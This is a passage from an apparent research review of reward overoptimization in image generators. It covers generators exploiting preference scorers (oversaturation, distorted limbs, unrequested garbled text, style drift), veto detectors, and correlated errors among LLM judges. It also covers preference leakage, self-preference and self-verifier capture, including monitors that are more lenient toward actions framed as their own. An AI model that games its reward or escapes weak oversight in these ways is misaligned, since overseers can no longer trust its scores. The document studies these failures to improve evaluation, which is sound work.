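All four rewards also led to distorted objects, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The researchers' test on 202 pairs of images, described earlier, helps to explain why. HPS was barely better than chance at preferring the image without a defect. Two other quality scorers were worse than chance, with Aesthetic Score preferring that image in 84 pairs and MANIQA in 80. A scorer that performs at chance doesn't penalise defects, and one that performs below chance slightly rewards them.

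Even so, training on a flawed score can improve a weak generator. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro models on HPS and had GPT-4o grade their images on WISE, an image generation benchmark. Training improved the 1-billion-parameter model's consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's aesthetic quality from 0.55 to 0.65, but lowered its realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and slightly reduced its consistency.

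Ban and colleagues saw a similar difference between two stronger generators. After they trained FLUX.2-dev on their preference model alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the result to the original 51% of the time. They trained Ideogram 4, which started with a higher Arena rating, on the same preference model plus a reward for rendering text correctly, and Gemini preferred the result only 27% of the time. A good generator may have less to learn from a preference model, and exploiting that model may do it more damage, although two pairs of generators are weak evidence for a general rule.

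The damage can also appear quickly. When Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated and collapsed near step 160. Training on UnifiedReward, a vision-language scorer, made the images unnaturally dark instead.

PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer, none of which were used in training, all rated the HPSv2-trained model slightly above the original. But the model did worse on content checks. Its score on the checklist benchmark UniGenBench fell from 61.3 to 58.8, and its accuracy on GenEval's counting prompts fell from 72% to 63%. The preference scores may come from a point before the worst of the collapse, but anyone relying on them would have missed that the model was already getting worse at following prompts.

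Liu and colleagues had more success with a held-out scorer. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on their own preference model, DiNa-LRM, and used PickScore only as a check. The two scores rose together early in training, but later PickScore stalled or fell. By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes that didn't need them and drifting towards an animated style when the prompt didn't specify realism.

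These habits are probably exaggerations of real preferences. People often prefer a vivid picture to a dull one, so a scorer that learns this preference is right on average. But if more colour always raises the score, training will tend to keep adding it.

### What may differ for video

None of these runs trained a video generator, so their timings may not carry over to one. A video generator also has additional ways to raise a score. Suppose an image scorer rates every frame of a five-second clip and averages the results. If a hand has six fingers for a quarter of a second, the defect appears in only 5% of the frames and can have little effect on the average, though a viewer might notice it at once.

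A second problem is that a generator trained only on constancy and smoothness could produce still pictures, which score almost perfectly on both. Rewarding movement would counter this, but the generator might then add camera shake or pointless motion. These problems follow from how the scores are calculated, and training runs would be needed to show how often they occur. Liu and colleagues think that extending their method to tasks such as video would require new preference data and tests. They say such a scorer would have to assess, among other things, consistency over time, preservation of identity and physical plausibility.

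### Staying close to the original, or stopping early

Overoptimization gets worse as the generator moves away from its starting point, so an obvious remedy is to limit that movement with a KL penalty.

In the text experiment, the penalty worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that it made the gold score level off sooner. At the same distance from the original model, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but no measurable gain in gold score. The researchers caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

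The evidence from images is similar. Liu and colleagues report that the unwanted people and animation appeared later with a KL penalty, with tighter limits on how much each update could change the generator, or with continued training partly on its original task. The delay leaves more time to stop training, but the scorer still gives higher scores to the same faults.

Deciding when to stop training early requires a measure other than the training score. Ban and colleagues saved a version of the generator every 30 steps, had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare each of five versions with the original on 1,000 prompts, and kept the best. Choosing a winner and reporting its results on the same prompts tends to overstate how good it is. On a separate set of 791 prompts, their best model beat the original 60% of the time, compared with 66% on the first set. The researchers think the gains were smaller because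 the prompts were simpler, but selection may have contributed too.

Some runs have no good stopping point. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on PickScore alone, Gemini preferred the original model from the first check onwards, so stopping early could only limit how much worse the model got.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, apply a form of early stopping to individual scorers. A vision-language model checks for the mild distortions that tend to come before a collapse, using examples collected for each scorer. When it finds them, training drops the scorer responsible, returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues with the remaining scorers. They consider early detection essential because a generator is hard to recover once the distortions become obvious. They expect scorers that predict human choices poorly to fail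 first. On the two datasets they used, accuracy in predicting those choices ranged from 60% for CLIP to 88% for the best scorer.

### Comparing images with each other

GRPO can turn tiny differences in score into large advantages, and Wang and colleagues blame this for much of the collapse they saw. Their method, Pref-GRPO, uses a vision-language judge to compare every pair of images in a group. An image's reward is its win rate across its comparisons.

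Pref-GRPO raised FLUX.1-dev's UniGenBench score from 61.3 to 69.5, while training on UnifiedReward's numerical scores raised it to only 63.6. Its images also kept the original model's style and received the highest scores on all three held-out quality scorers. On a sample of 400 requirements, UniGenBench's automatic judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 83% of the time.

Pref-GRPO changes both the form of the reward and the judge, so the researchers also tested win rates calculated from UnifiedReward's scores. This greatly reduced the darkening but raised the UniGenBench score by only 0.7 points, from 63.6 to 64.3. Most of the 5.8-point advantage therefore came with the new judge, while win rates seem to have helped mainly with stability.

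Win rates still exaggerate small gaps between scores. With eight images and no ties, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whether the scores differ by a lot or by almost nothing. But win rates do limit the effect of an outlier. If one image scores far above seven others that are nearly equal, ordinary GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.65, while win rates give it 1.53. This may partly explain the extra stability, because a single image that exploits the scorer can't dominate the update as easily.

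The method also worked well when Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, with the UniGenBench score falling only from 69.5 to 67.9. This fits the earlier analysis, in which random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. A judge that consistently preferred darker images would be more dangerous, because darker images would have higher win rates in every group.

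Comparing all the pairs takes extra time. For groups of 8 images, calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. For groups of 16, it took 22 seconds instead of 5, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size.

### Mixing several scores

Another remedy is to combine scorers with different weaknesses. Ba and colleagues found that after 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but two preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Including a preference score in the reward would penalise such a fall.

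Simple mixtures of scores have had limited success. Hong and colleagues added Grounding DINO to HPS, which made training steadier, but the images were still oversaturated and contained distorted objects. Wang and colleagues added CLIP to HPSv2. This brought the UniGenBench score back to 61.8, slightly above the original model's 61.3, but only partly reduced the oversaturation.

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with an existing recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, and adds GenEval's object checks and a text-reading reward at certain stages. Gemini preferred the result to the original only 29% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 40%, so using five scorers was evidently not enough by itself to prevent a decline in quality.

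Differences in scale are one reason. Suppose preference scores in a batch typically vary by 3 points, while the share of checklist questions answered yes varies by 0.1. If the two are simply added, a typical difference in preference counts thirty times as much as a typical difference in the checklist score. Ban and colleagues correct for this by subtracting each score's batch average and dividing by its standard deviation before adding the scores.

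A total score can also hide a loss on one of its parts. An image that gains two points for appeal and loses one for content has a higher total, even if the missing content was what the user mainly wanted. Ba and colleagues therefore treat one image as better than another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. For each prompt, they find the images that no other candidate beats in this sense and train the generator to move its other images towards those scores. Each prompt also gets its own target this way, because the highest achievable score varies between prompts.

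With this method, 48% of images improved on the baseline on both scores in a set of two, and 17% improved on all four scores in a larger set. If each score had been an independent coin toss, we would expect 25% and 6%. In the reported human evaluation, judges preferred the method's results nearly 80% of the time, which is more direct evidence than any combination of automatic scores.

Reweighting a set of scorers can't correct a fault that they all miss. HPS and Grounding DINO are both poor at detecting distorted objects, so the sum of their scores can't penalise a duplicated limb much.

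### Adding a detector for defects

Hong and colleagues tried to fill this gap with ArtifactReward, which needed only about 200 labelled images. It prompts a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to say whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the model's probability of answering "no", divided by its combined probability of answering "yes" or "no".

The researchers improved the vision-language model's instruction without retraining the model. They had a language model examine the vision-language model's mistakes and suggest new wordings, then kept the wordings that best separated good images from defective ones. An example of the final instruction includes irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, along with a direction to ignore deliberate surrealism.

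ArtifactReward gave the image without a defect the higher score in 161 of the 202 test pairs and gave equal scores in two, an accuracy of 80%. This figure may be too high if the images used to tune the instruction overlap with the test pairs.

Adding ArtifactReward during training also made images more realistic. For the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro trained on HPS, it raised the realism score on WISE from 0.47 to 0.66, well above the original model's 0.55. Aesthetic quality fell from 0.65 to 0.58, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour. Consistency with the prompt recovered only slightly and stayed just below the original model's level. GPT-4o gave all these scores, so they don't measure how much people would notice the improvement.

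ArtifactReward chose the defective image in 39 of the pairs. When ArtifactReward is part of the reward, a generator can score higher by producing the kinds of defect it misses, or by making simple images in which little can go wrong.

### The Arena recipe

Ban and colleagues combined several of these remedies and tested the results with blind human votes. Their preference model is based on about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators.

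Training the preference model on more votes helped, but with diminishing returns. The researchers repeated the first stage of their recipe using preference models trained on different numbers of votes. According to Gemini, the resulting versions of FLUX.2-dev beat the original 54% of the time with 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000, 61% with 500,000 and 64% with the full set.

The next table shows how the reward developed. Each figure is how often a judge preferred the trained FLUX.2-dev to the original, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points.

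| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 51% | 42% |
| Checklist of requested content only | 37% | 37% |
| Both | 59% | 56% |
| Both, plus a checklist against unrequested content for strict prompts | 64% | 56% |
| The same, plus vetoes for known exploits | 63% | 57% |
| Average of the last two models | 66% | 57% |

With the preference model alone, the images became steadily less faithful to their prompts, though their aesthetic quality held up. With the checklist alone, they lost detail and sometimes the requested style. Combining the two worked much better but encouraged the generator to make requested objects too obvious. When a prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

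The second checklist discourages such additions. It applies only to prompts that call for strict adherence, about 3,100 of the 10,000 used in training. When the researchers applied it to every prompt, Gemini's figure fell from 64% to 60%. In one example, a flat white field replaced the background details.

The researchers then examined 205 failures of the resulting model and found two recurring exploits. The model added garbled writing that nobody had requested, and it made images look like photographs when the prompt specified another style. They wrote a detector for each exploit. The one for garbled writing needs only one image. The other compares the image with one the original model made from the same prompt, because it is hard to tell from a single image whether training has made the style more photographic.

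These detectors act as a veto on the preference score. If z is the rescaled preference score, and v is 1 when a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the score used in training is

z′ = z − v × max(z, 0)

Suppose an attractive image has a preference score of z = 1.5. If it contains garbled writing, the score drops to 0. An unattractive image with z = −0.8 stays at −0.8 with or without garbled writing. So the generator isn't rewarded just for avoiding garbled writing, for example by making a dull image with no writing in it.

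An ordinary bonus for passing the detectors would reward that dull image. Ban and colleagues tested such a bonus. In Gemini's comparisons, the model trained with the bonus beat the original 53% of the time, while the model trained with the veto did so 63% of the time. With PickScore as the preference model, the figures were 42% and 57%.

The veto is fairly mild. It removes any advantage an image gets from its appeal but doesn't push its preference score below the batch average, so an image with garbled writing can still be reinforced if it does well on the checklists.

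Adding the vetoes also brought no overall gain, as the table shows. The model with vetoes won more often on faithfulness and clean writing, while the model without them did particularly well on composition. Averaging the two models' weights gave the best result, but the improvement from 64% to 66% is within the margin of error.

The recipe depends on someone noticing each exploit. Its detectors cover the two the researchers found, and a longer run or a different generator might produce others. The researchers saw no clear exploit with Ideogram 4 and used no vetoes, but they had to add a text-reading reward because training had damaged the model's ability to render text.

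### The verdict of Arena's voters

In blind votes on Arena, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 ± 19 points and Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 ± 4 to 1224 ± 13. Ban and colleagues don't say whether the margins are standard errors or 95% intervals, but the FLUX.2-dev gain would be convincing either way.

Whether the margins are 95% intervals or standard errors matters a great deal for Ideogram 4. Its gain is about 20 ± 14 points if the margins are independent. If they are 95% intervals, the gain is probably real but could be as small as 6 points. If they are standard errors, the gain is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and chance could easily produce a difference that large. The margins also don't cover variation between training runs, because the experiments used a single random seed.

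We can convert the gains into expected win rates and compare them with the automatic judges' verdicts.

| Trained model against its original | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Implied by Arena scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 66% | 57% | 60% |
| Ideogram 4 | 55% | 62% | 53% |

The comparison is rough because Arena's scores come from votes on different prompts and against many other models. Still, both judges correctly predicted an improvement for FLUX.2-dev, and for Ideogram 4 if its gain is real. They were less reliable about the size of the improvements. GPT-5.4 rated Ideogram 4's improvement as larger than FLUX.2-dev's, while the voters' scores suggest that FLUX.2-dev improved more.

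Arena supplied the votes used to build the preference model, the prompts for training and the final evaluation, and all the researchers have ties to the company that runs it. The result still isn't circular, because voters judged new images without knowing which model had made them, and the preference model was not used in the final evaluation. If FLUX.2-dev had only learned to exploit the preference model, it would have been unlikely to gain 69 points from human votes.

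But the final voters came from the same population as the people whose votes shaped the reward. If Arena's users like more dramatic lighting than professional illustrators do, the generator would have learned that taste in training and the final voters would have favoured it. The result is good evidence that Arena's users prefer the new FLUX.2-dev on the kinds of prompt they write, but weaker evidence about anyone else. Because such votes contain little information about missing objects, a higher Arena score also doesn't establish that the checklists made the images more faithful.

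## Scorers that learned from the same data as the generator

If a scorer and a generator learn from the same data, or if one learns from the other, they can pick up the same mistakes. The scorer then accepts the errors that the generator tends to make. Similarly, Arena's final voters could share the tastes of the voters behind the reward.

### Two judges that are both 85% accurate

Suppose a generator gets 20% of prompts wrong and a judge misjudges 15% of outputs. If the judge's errors are independent of the generator's, it accepts 15% of the bad outputs and rejects 15% of the good ones. A judge with the same error rate, but whose errors overlap with the generator's, might instead accept 60% of the bad outputs and reject only 3.75% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the first judge would accept 30 bad ones and reject 120 good ones, while the second would accept 120 bad ones and reject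 30 good ones.

| | Independent judge | Overlapping judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 680 of 800 | 770 of 800 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 30 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 4% | 13% |
| Youden index | 0.70 | 0.36 |

Without a judge, 20% of the outputs would be wrong. Although the two judges are equally accurate, the independent judge cuts this to about 4%, while the overlapping judge cuts it only to about 13%.

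The Youden index does separate them, but only if someone measures it on this generator's outputs. The overlapping judge might do much better on another generator's outputs, because it doesn't share that generator's mistakes. Its errors are also unlikely to be random. If it misses so many mistakes because neither it nor the generator can count, it will accept nearly all counting errors, and training won't remove them.

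### ImageNet on both sides

The clearest early case is Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares images using features learned from ImageNet. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) found that the parts of a generated portrait that most affected the distance were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, but it has categories for seat belts and bow ties.

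The researchers then tried to lower the distance without improving the images. They generated 250,000 portraits with the image generator StyleGAN2 and sampled 50,000 of them with probabilities chosen to minimize the distance. The distance fell by 66%, although the generator hadn't changed and the portraits with the highest and lowest probabilities had visible flaws about equally often. The researchers also recalculated the distance for the same selection using features from other networks.

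| Source of the features | What the network learned from | Fall in the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | ImageNet categories | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet categories | 37% |
| SwAV | Images without category labels | 13% |
| CLIP | Captioned pictures | 4% |

ResNet-50 is a different network from Inception, but it learned the same categories, so anyone using it to check Inception's scores would still have seen what looked like a large improvement.

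This can also happen by accident. StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN are generative adversarial networks, so each trains against a second network, the discriminator, that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Projected FastGAN's discriminator builds on a network trained on ImageNet. Projected FastGAN's distance was about as good as StyleGAN2's, but people had judged its faces to be worse, and its distance based on CLIP features was also worse. Nobody had trained Projected FastGAN on the distance itself. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think information about ImageNet categories leaked into the generator through its discriminator.

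Some alternatives have the same weakness. Kernel Inception Distance was just as misleading on the selected portraits, and the usual precision and recall measures for images also use features from ImageNet classifiers. The researchers still consider Fréchet Inception Distance dependable for following a single training run. When comparing very different generators, they recommend checking any improvement with features from a network that wasn't trained on ImageNet.

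### CLIP on both sides

CLIP features worked well as a check here because neither generator used CLIP. Many later generators use it, including several versions of Stable Diffusion, which process prompts with CLIP's text encoder. The scorers CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 also use CLIP.

If CLIP's features hardly distinguish "left of" from "right of", the generator has little information about where to place objects. A scorer that uses the same text network then has little basis for penalising the wrong arrangement, so it fails on the same prompts as the generator.

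It is hard to say how much of the overlap comes from CLIP itself. Captions on the web rarely specify left and right, so a network trained from scratch on them might well have the same weakness. CLIP's role is also unclear in the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, where PickScore and ImageReward both missed the damage that training on HPSv2 did to counting. PickScore and HPSv2 are both built from CLIP, which could explain PickScore's failure, but ImageReward doesn't use CLIP. The likelier cause is that human preference votes are weak evidence about content, which affects any scorer trained on them.

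### Preference leakage

A scorer can also overlap with a generator when the language model that judges the generator's results is related to the one that wrote its training examples. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model, called a student, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

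To measure the leakage for one student, they compared the win rate it got from its related judge with the average of the win rates it got from the two judges in the comparison:

leakage = (win rate from related judge − average win rate) / average win rate

If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage is 20%. The reported score is the average leakage for the two students.

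For students based on Mistral-7B, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o against Gemini and about zero for GPT-4o against Llama 3.3. Using the same model to write the training data and judge the students therefore doesn't always cause leakage. The researchers then kept to the GPT and Gemini pair and varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data.

| Relation of the data's author to the judge | Leakage score |
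|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The students' outputs carried traces of their teachers' style. A small classifier correctly identified a student's teacher, out of three, 82% of the time. The judges did little better than guessing when asked to recognise their own students, so they seem to respond to the style without identifying its source. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic traits reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

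Leakage also depended on the training method. When the large model only chose between two answers that the student had written, the leakage score was 5.2%. Copying a model's answers may therefore be riskier than learning from its choices, which is closer to how a scorer guides a generator. However, the comparison covers only one pair of teachers.

The leakage score compares the judges only with each other. If GPT-4o likes long explanations and Gemini likes short ones, their students will produce a positive score even if people are evenly divided on length. Li and colleagues therefore also used pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4:

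error bias = P(judge picks the student, given that people preferred the other) − P(judge picks the other, given that people preferred the student)

A judge that errs equally in both directions has an error bias of zero. GPT-4's error bias was 17.8 percentage points in favour of its student models, so its judgments differed from human preferences and not only from another model's. Adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points, while asking it to reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6.

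### Judges of their own outputs

The overlap is most direct when a model judges its own outputs. Researchers have repeatedly found that language models rate their own answers highly. This is not necessarily bias, because a model that writes better answers than its competitors should rate its own higher.

Attempts to rule this out have had mixed results. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) summarises several. Mahbub and Feng altered answers to disguise their authorship, and self-preference fell, but it recovered when they removed more of the stylistic differences. This suggests that style explains only part of the preference. Khullar and colleagues found that models monitoring for unsafe actions were more lenient when the layout of a conversation implied that the actions were their own, but stating this outright had no such effect. Guey and Bougault detected no self-preference when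 models judged revisions of their own drafts that a verifier had already checked.

Zhang tested two frontier models on incorrect code that had passed a weak set of tests. The models were poor at spotting such errors in their own code. Even the best reader Zhang tried did much worse on these errors than on a weaker model's errors. But a test designed to isolate the effect of authorship was inconclusive, so errors that survive in a strong model's code may simply be hard to find, whoever wrote them.

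### Mistakes shared across companies

Choosing a judge from a different company reduces some of these risks, but less than we might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but even after controlling for company, more accurate models had more similar errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

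Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more than 33% of the time. The reason for the agreement hardly matters when choosing a judge, because a judge that tends to make the same mistake as the generator will accept the wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues showed the effect by using one model's answers to grade other models' answers. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own provider, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

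Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA to separate this similarity from accuracy. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement we would expect from independent models with the same accuracies:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

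Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 49% of the time and they would give the same wrong answer 3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, CAPA is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to every option.)

Nine judge models marked written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Errors shared by the judge and the small Qwen model could produce this result even without a bias towards related models.

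Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have become more capable.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

A majority vote among several judges can carry far fewer effective votes than there are judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that nine frontier models from seven families carried about two effective votes. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people.

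The number of effective votes depends on the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

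People disagree on many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. Human annotators' errors also overlapped, but less, and the corresponding number of effective votes was 5.8.

Some of those judges are now old, but the errors of newer ones seem to overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as they were between three Gemini models.

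Errors in the benchmark could account for much of this. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 4% of the pairs, the judges would appear to be about 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.46, even though their real errors were uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were right only 63% of the time, so wrong labels would account for a much smaller part of their apparent errors.

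Judges with independent errors improve a panel only if they are also accurate enough. Adding five small open-weight models to six frontier models raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

For training, the most important property of a panel of judges is whether it makes the same errors as the generator. Three judges that all accept hands with six fingers will approve the same bad images as one such judge would, and their agreement will make the approval look better supported.

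### What repeated training converges to

A single round of filtering lets through some mistakes that the scorer shares with the generator, and developers often run many rounds. Without a filter, training on generated data can cause model collapse, in which quality declines as generated examples replace real ones.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved that an imperfect verifier can prevent this in a simplified case. A model learns to sort examples into two classes from an unlimited supply of generated labels, a share p of which are wrong. The verifier keeps a share φ of the right labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. The trained model becomes perfectly accurate if

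p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns exactly the wrong answers if p is above that threshold. The condition amounts to saying that more right labels than wrong ones must survive the filter. For the overlapping judge in the earlier example, φ is 0.9625 and ψ is 0.6, so the threshold is 62%. A generator that is wrong 20% of the time would be well within it.

This is encouraging, but an overall error rate can hide a failure on one kind of prompt. Suppose the generator gets 80% of its left-and-right prompts wrong, and the judge accepts 90% of those bad pictures and 96% of the correct ones. Then about 79% of the pictures it accepts for these prompts are wrong. Training on them would reinforce the mistake, even if the average error rate over all prompts was low. Gupta and Joshi describe a related result from mathematics, where training a model on its own wrong answers as if they were correct lowered its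 accuracy. A method that corrects for random label errors didn't help, even when the researchers gave it the true error rate.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied many rounds of training on verified synthetic data in linear regression, where the aim is to estimate unknown numbers from noisy data. Their verifier has its own estimate and accepts any data point close enough to it. Filtering makes the generator's estimate less noisy but also pulls it towards the verifier's. Over many rounds, the generator converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Making the verifier stricter changes only how quickly this happens.

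Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 11. A generator that starts at 13 improves, because its error shrinks from 3 to 1. One that starts at 8 passes 10 on its way to 11, so stopping early would have given a better result. One that starts at 10.5 only gets worse, because its error grows from 0.5 to 1.

A scorer that learned from the same data as the generator is likely to have a similar estimate. If the generator starts at 13 and the scorer's estimate is 12.8, the scorer will accept most of what the generator produces, and even many rounds of training will remove little of the error. Improvement has to come from information the scorer has and the generator lacks. Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike.

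Graded scores have a different effect. Yi and colleagues describe work by Ferbach and colleagues showing that repeated selection by a reward drives the generator towards the highest-reward outputs and reduces diversity. If a scorer slightly prefers portraits lit from one side, enough rounds of selection would leave only those portraits.

These proofs concern much simpler systems than an image generator, but small experiments are consistent with them. Yi and colleagues trained a model to draw handwritten digits from only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000. Without a filter, the digits degraded badly. Their analysis assumes each round uses only generated data, but earlier work they cite found that mixing in real data makes retraining more stable.

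### When familiarity helps

Avoiding all overlap would also be a mistake, because scorers need training on the kind of output they score. PickScore and HPSv2 lose accuracy on images from newer generators, and training them on human choices between such images would probably help.

Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and then selected some of them for further training. Llama-2's own selections led to better results than those of Llama-3, a stronger model. The researchers concluded that a stronger model is not automatically a better selector. With only one pair of models, we can't tell whether Llama-2's selections were better because it was judging its own writing or for some other reason.

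A scorer trained on a generator's outputs can learn to recognize the generator's mistakes if people label those outputs. If a related model labels the same outputs, the scorer may learn to accept the mistakes instead.

### Telling familiarity from a shared blind spot

To test whether an overlap is harmful, we can have people identify bad outputs from the generator, then compare how many the scorer accepts with how many an unrelated scorer of similar overall accuracy accepts. The rates below are illustrative.

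| Related scorer accepts | Unrelated scorer accepts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | The related scorer shares the generator's blind spots |
| 15% | 40% | Familiarity helps the related scorer find mistakes |
| 60% | 60% | The mistakes are hard to detect, or both scorers share them |

Both scorers should also judge good outputs, since a scorer could accept few bad ones simply by rejecting nearly everything. Repeating the test with a second generator helps to show whether a scorer is too lenient only with outputs from the generator it shares data with, or with outputs in general. The measurement of GPT-4's error bias lacks this comparison, so the style of its student models might have misled an unrelated judge just as much.

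Agreement between two automatic scorers can't replace the human labels, because the scorers would also agree if both had missed the same mistake. The average correlation between judges' errors can mislead too. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority's verdicts become less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and identify shared mistakes.

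The set can be small if the overlap is severe. With 50 bad outputs, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points around an acceptance rate of 60% and 10 points around a rate of 15%, enough to tell the two rates apart. A generator that is wrong 20% of the time would produce 50 bad outputs in about 250 attempts. But if the blind spot is limited to counting or telling left from right, a random sample may include few relevant prompts, so people would need to check each suspected weakness separately.

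## Scorers that share weights with the generator, and fixed scorers that fall behind

A scorer that works well at the start of training can stop working later, even if its errors were unrelated to the generator's. If the two share weights, every update to the generator also changes the scorer. If the scorer is fixed, the generator can start producing outputs that the scorer was never accurate on. In both cases the score can keep rising while quality falls, so the score alone won't reveal the problem.

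### A generator that scores its own images

Some recent image generators are unified models, which can both make images and answer questions about them. A unified model can therefore score its own images. It can score an image before decoding it into pixels, by reading the latent, a compressed version of the image. Scoring this way takes little compute and requires no second model.

In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained a unified model called Scale-RAE on two kinds of score computed with the model itself. The semantic score is the strength of the model's "yes" when it judges whether the image matches the prompt. The denoising score measures how accurately the model predicts the way back to the original latent after noise is added.

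They computed each score with two versions of the scorer. Training kept Scale-RAE's original weights fixed and learned a small set of adjustments, called an adapter. The shared scorer used the original weights plus the current adapter, while the frozen scorer used the original weights alone. All four combinations trained the same adapters in the generator, so within each kind of score only the scorer's weights differed. Each combination had five training runs of 2,000 steps, with 12 images per prompt.

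The researchers blocked the gradient that would have directly adjusted the shared weights to make the scorer give the same output a higher score. The scorer therefore changed only as a side effect of changes to the generator.

| Score | Scorer's weights | Change in GenEval, in points | Variety within a group of images (original = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | 91% |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | 85% |
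| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | 60% |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | 56% |

With the semantic score, the model's ratings of its own images rose while the average rating from three outside preference models, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, fell. Chen and Pan call this combination self-verifier capture. Scores on DPG-Bench, another test of how well images match their prompts, fell by 3.0 points with the frozen scorer and 3.9 with the shared one.

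Most of the damage therefore occurred even with the scorer frozen. The generator found images that the scorer overrated. These images stayed within the range that covers 95% of the original model's samples, but they no longer quite matched the prompt. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer instead, and a white truck became a van.

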